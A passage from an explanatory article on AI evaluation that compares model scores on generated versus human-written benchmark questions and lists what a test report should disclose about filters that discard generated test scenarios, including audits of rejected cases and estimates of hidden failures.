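| Qwen 2.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last place to first, though some changes in rank may be due to chance because the samples were small. Llama 3.3, however, did worse on the generated version of CondaQA when models had to answer a question correctly for several slightly different versions of a passage. The models are old, but the comparison still shows that checking a test's validity doesn't ensure that it is difficult.

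The results don't show whether the generator or the filter made the questions easier. Gill and colleagues leave open whether their step-by-step prompts and checks made the questions more valid but less difficult. Auditing the rejected questions could help answer this. If the valid ones were as hard as the human-written questions, the filter would be the main cause. If they were as easy as the accepted questions, loosening the filter wouldn't help, and the developers would need a better generator or human authors.

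### What a test report should disclose

A reader can't interpret a failure rate without knowing which scenarios the developers left out. The table lists what a test report should include, with figures from the 20,000-scenario example where they apply.

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| The filter | its purpose, rules or judge model, threshold, version and the person responsible for it |
| Amount removed | 4,000 of 20,000 candidates, with the number of rewritten scenarios and retries |
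| Uneven losses | rejection rates by reason, topic, language and length |
| Audit of the rejects | 11 genuine failures in 300 sampled scenarios, for an estimated total of 140 with a standard error of 44 |
| Hidden share | about 30 per cent, with a range of roughly 14 to 42 per cent |
| Bands without failures | none found in 100 extreme rejects, which still allows about 30 in that band |
| Judges | how many there were, whether they knew the filter's verdict and how often they disagreed |
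| Incident test | how many real incidents the filter rejected and how many the generator couldn't produce |
| Accepted scenarios | their length, variety and difficulty compared with recorded or human-written ones |

The estimates apply to one version of the system. When developers release a new version, they can reuse the judgements about which scenarios could occur, but they have to rerun the rejected scenarios in the sample because the new version may fail on different ones. If the filter changes, they need a new sample.

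Outsiders also need a way to question the filter. Dodge and colleagues recommend giving people a place to report problems with a data set, and they published C4 both with and without the pages that the word list removed. A developer may have good reason not to publish rejected scenarios that contain working attacks, but could still show them to an independent auditor.

The most important figure is the estimated number of genuine failures the filter removed, and it should appear next to the failure rate, where readers will see it. In the example, one sentence is enough: "The system had 320 genuine failures in 16,000 accepted scenarios, and we estimate that our filter removed another 50 to 230."
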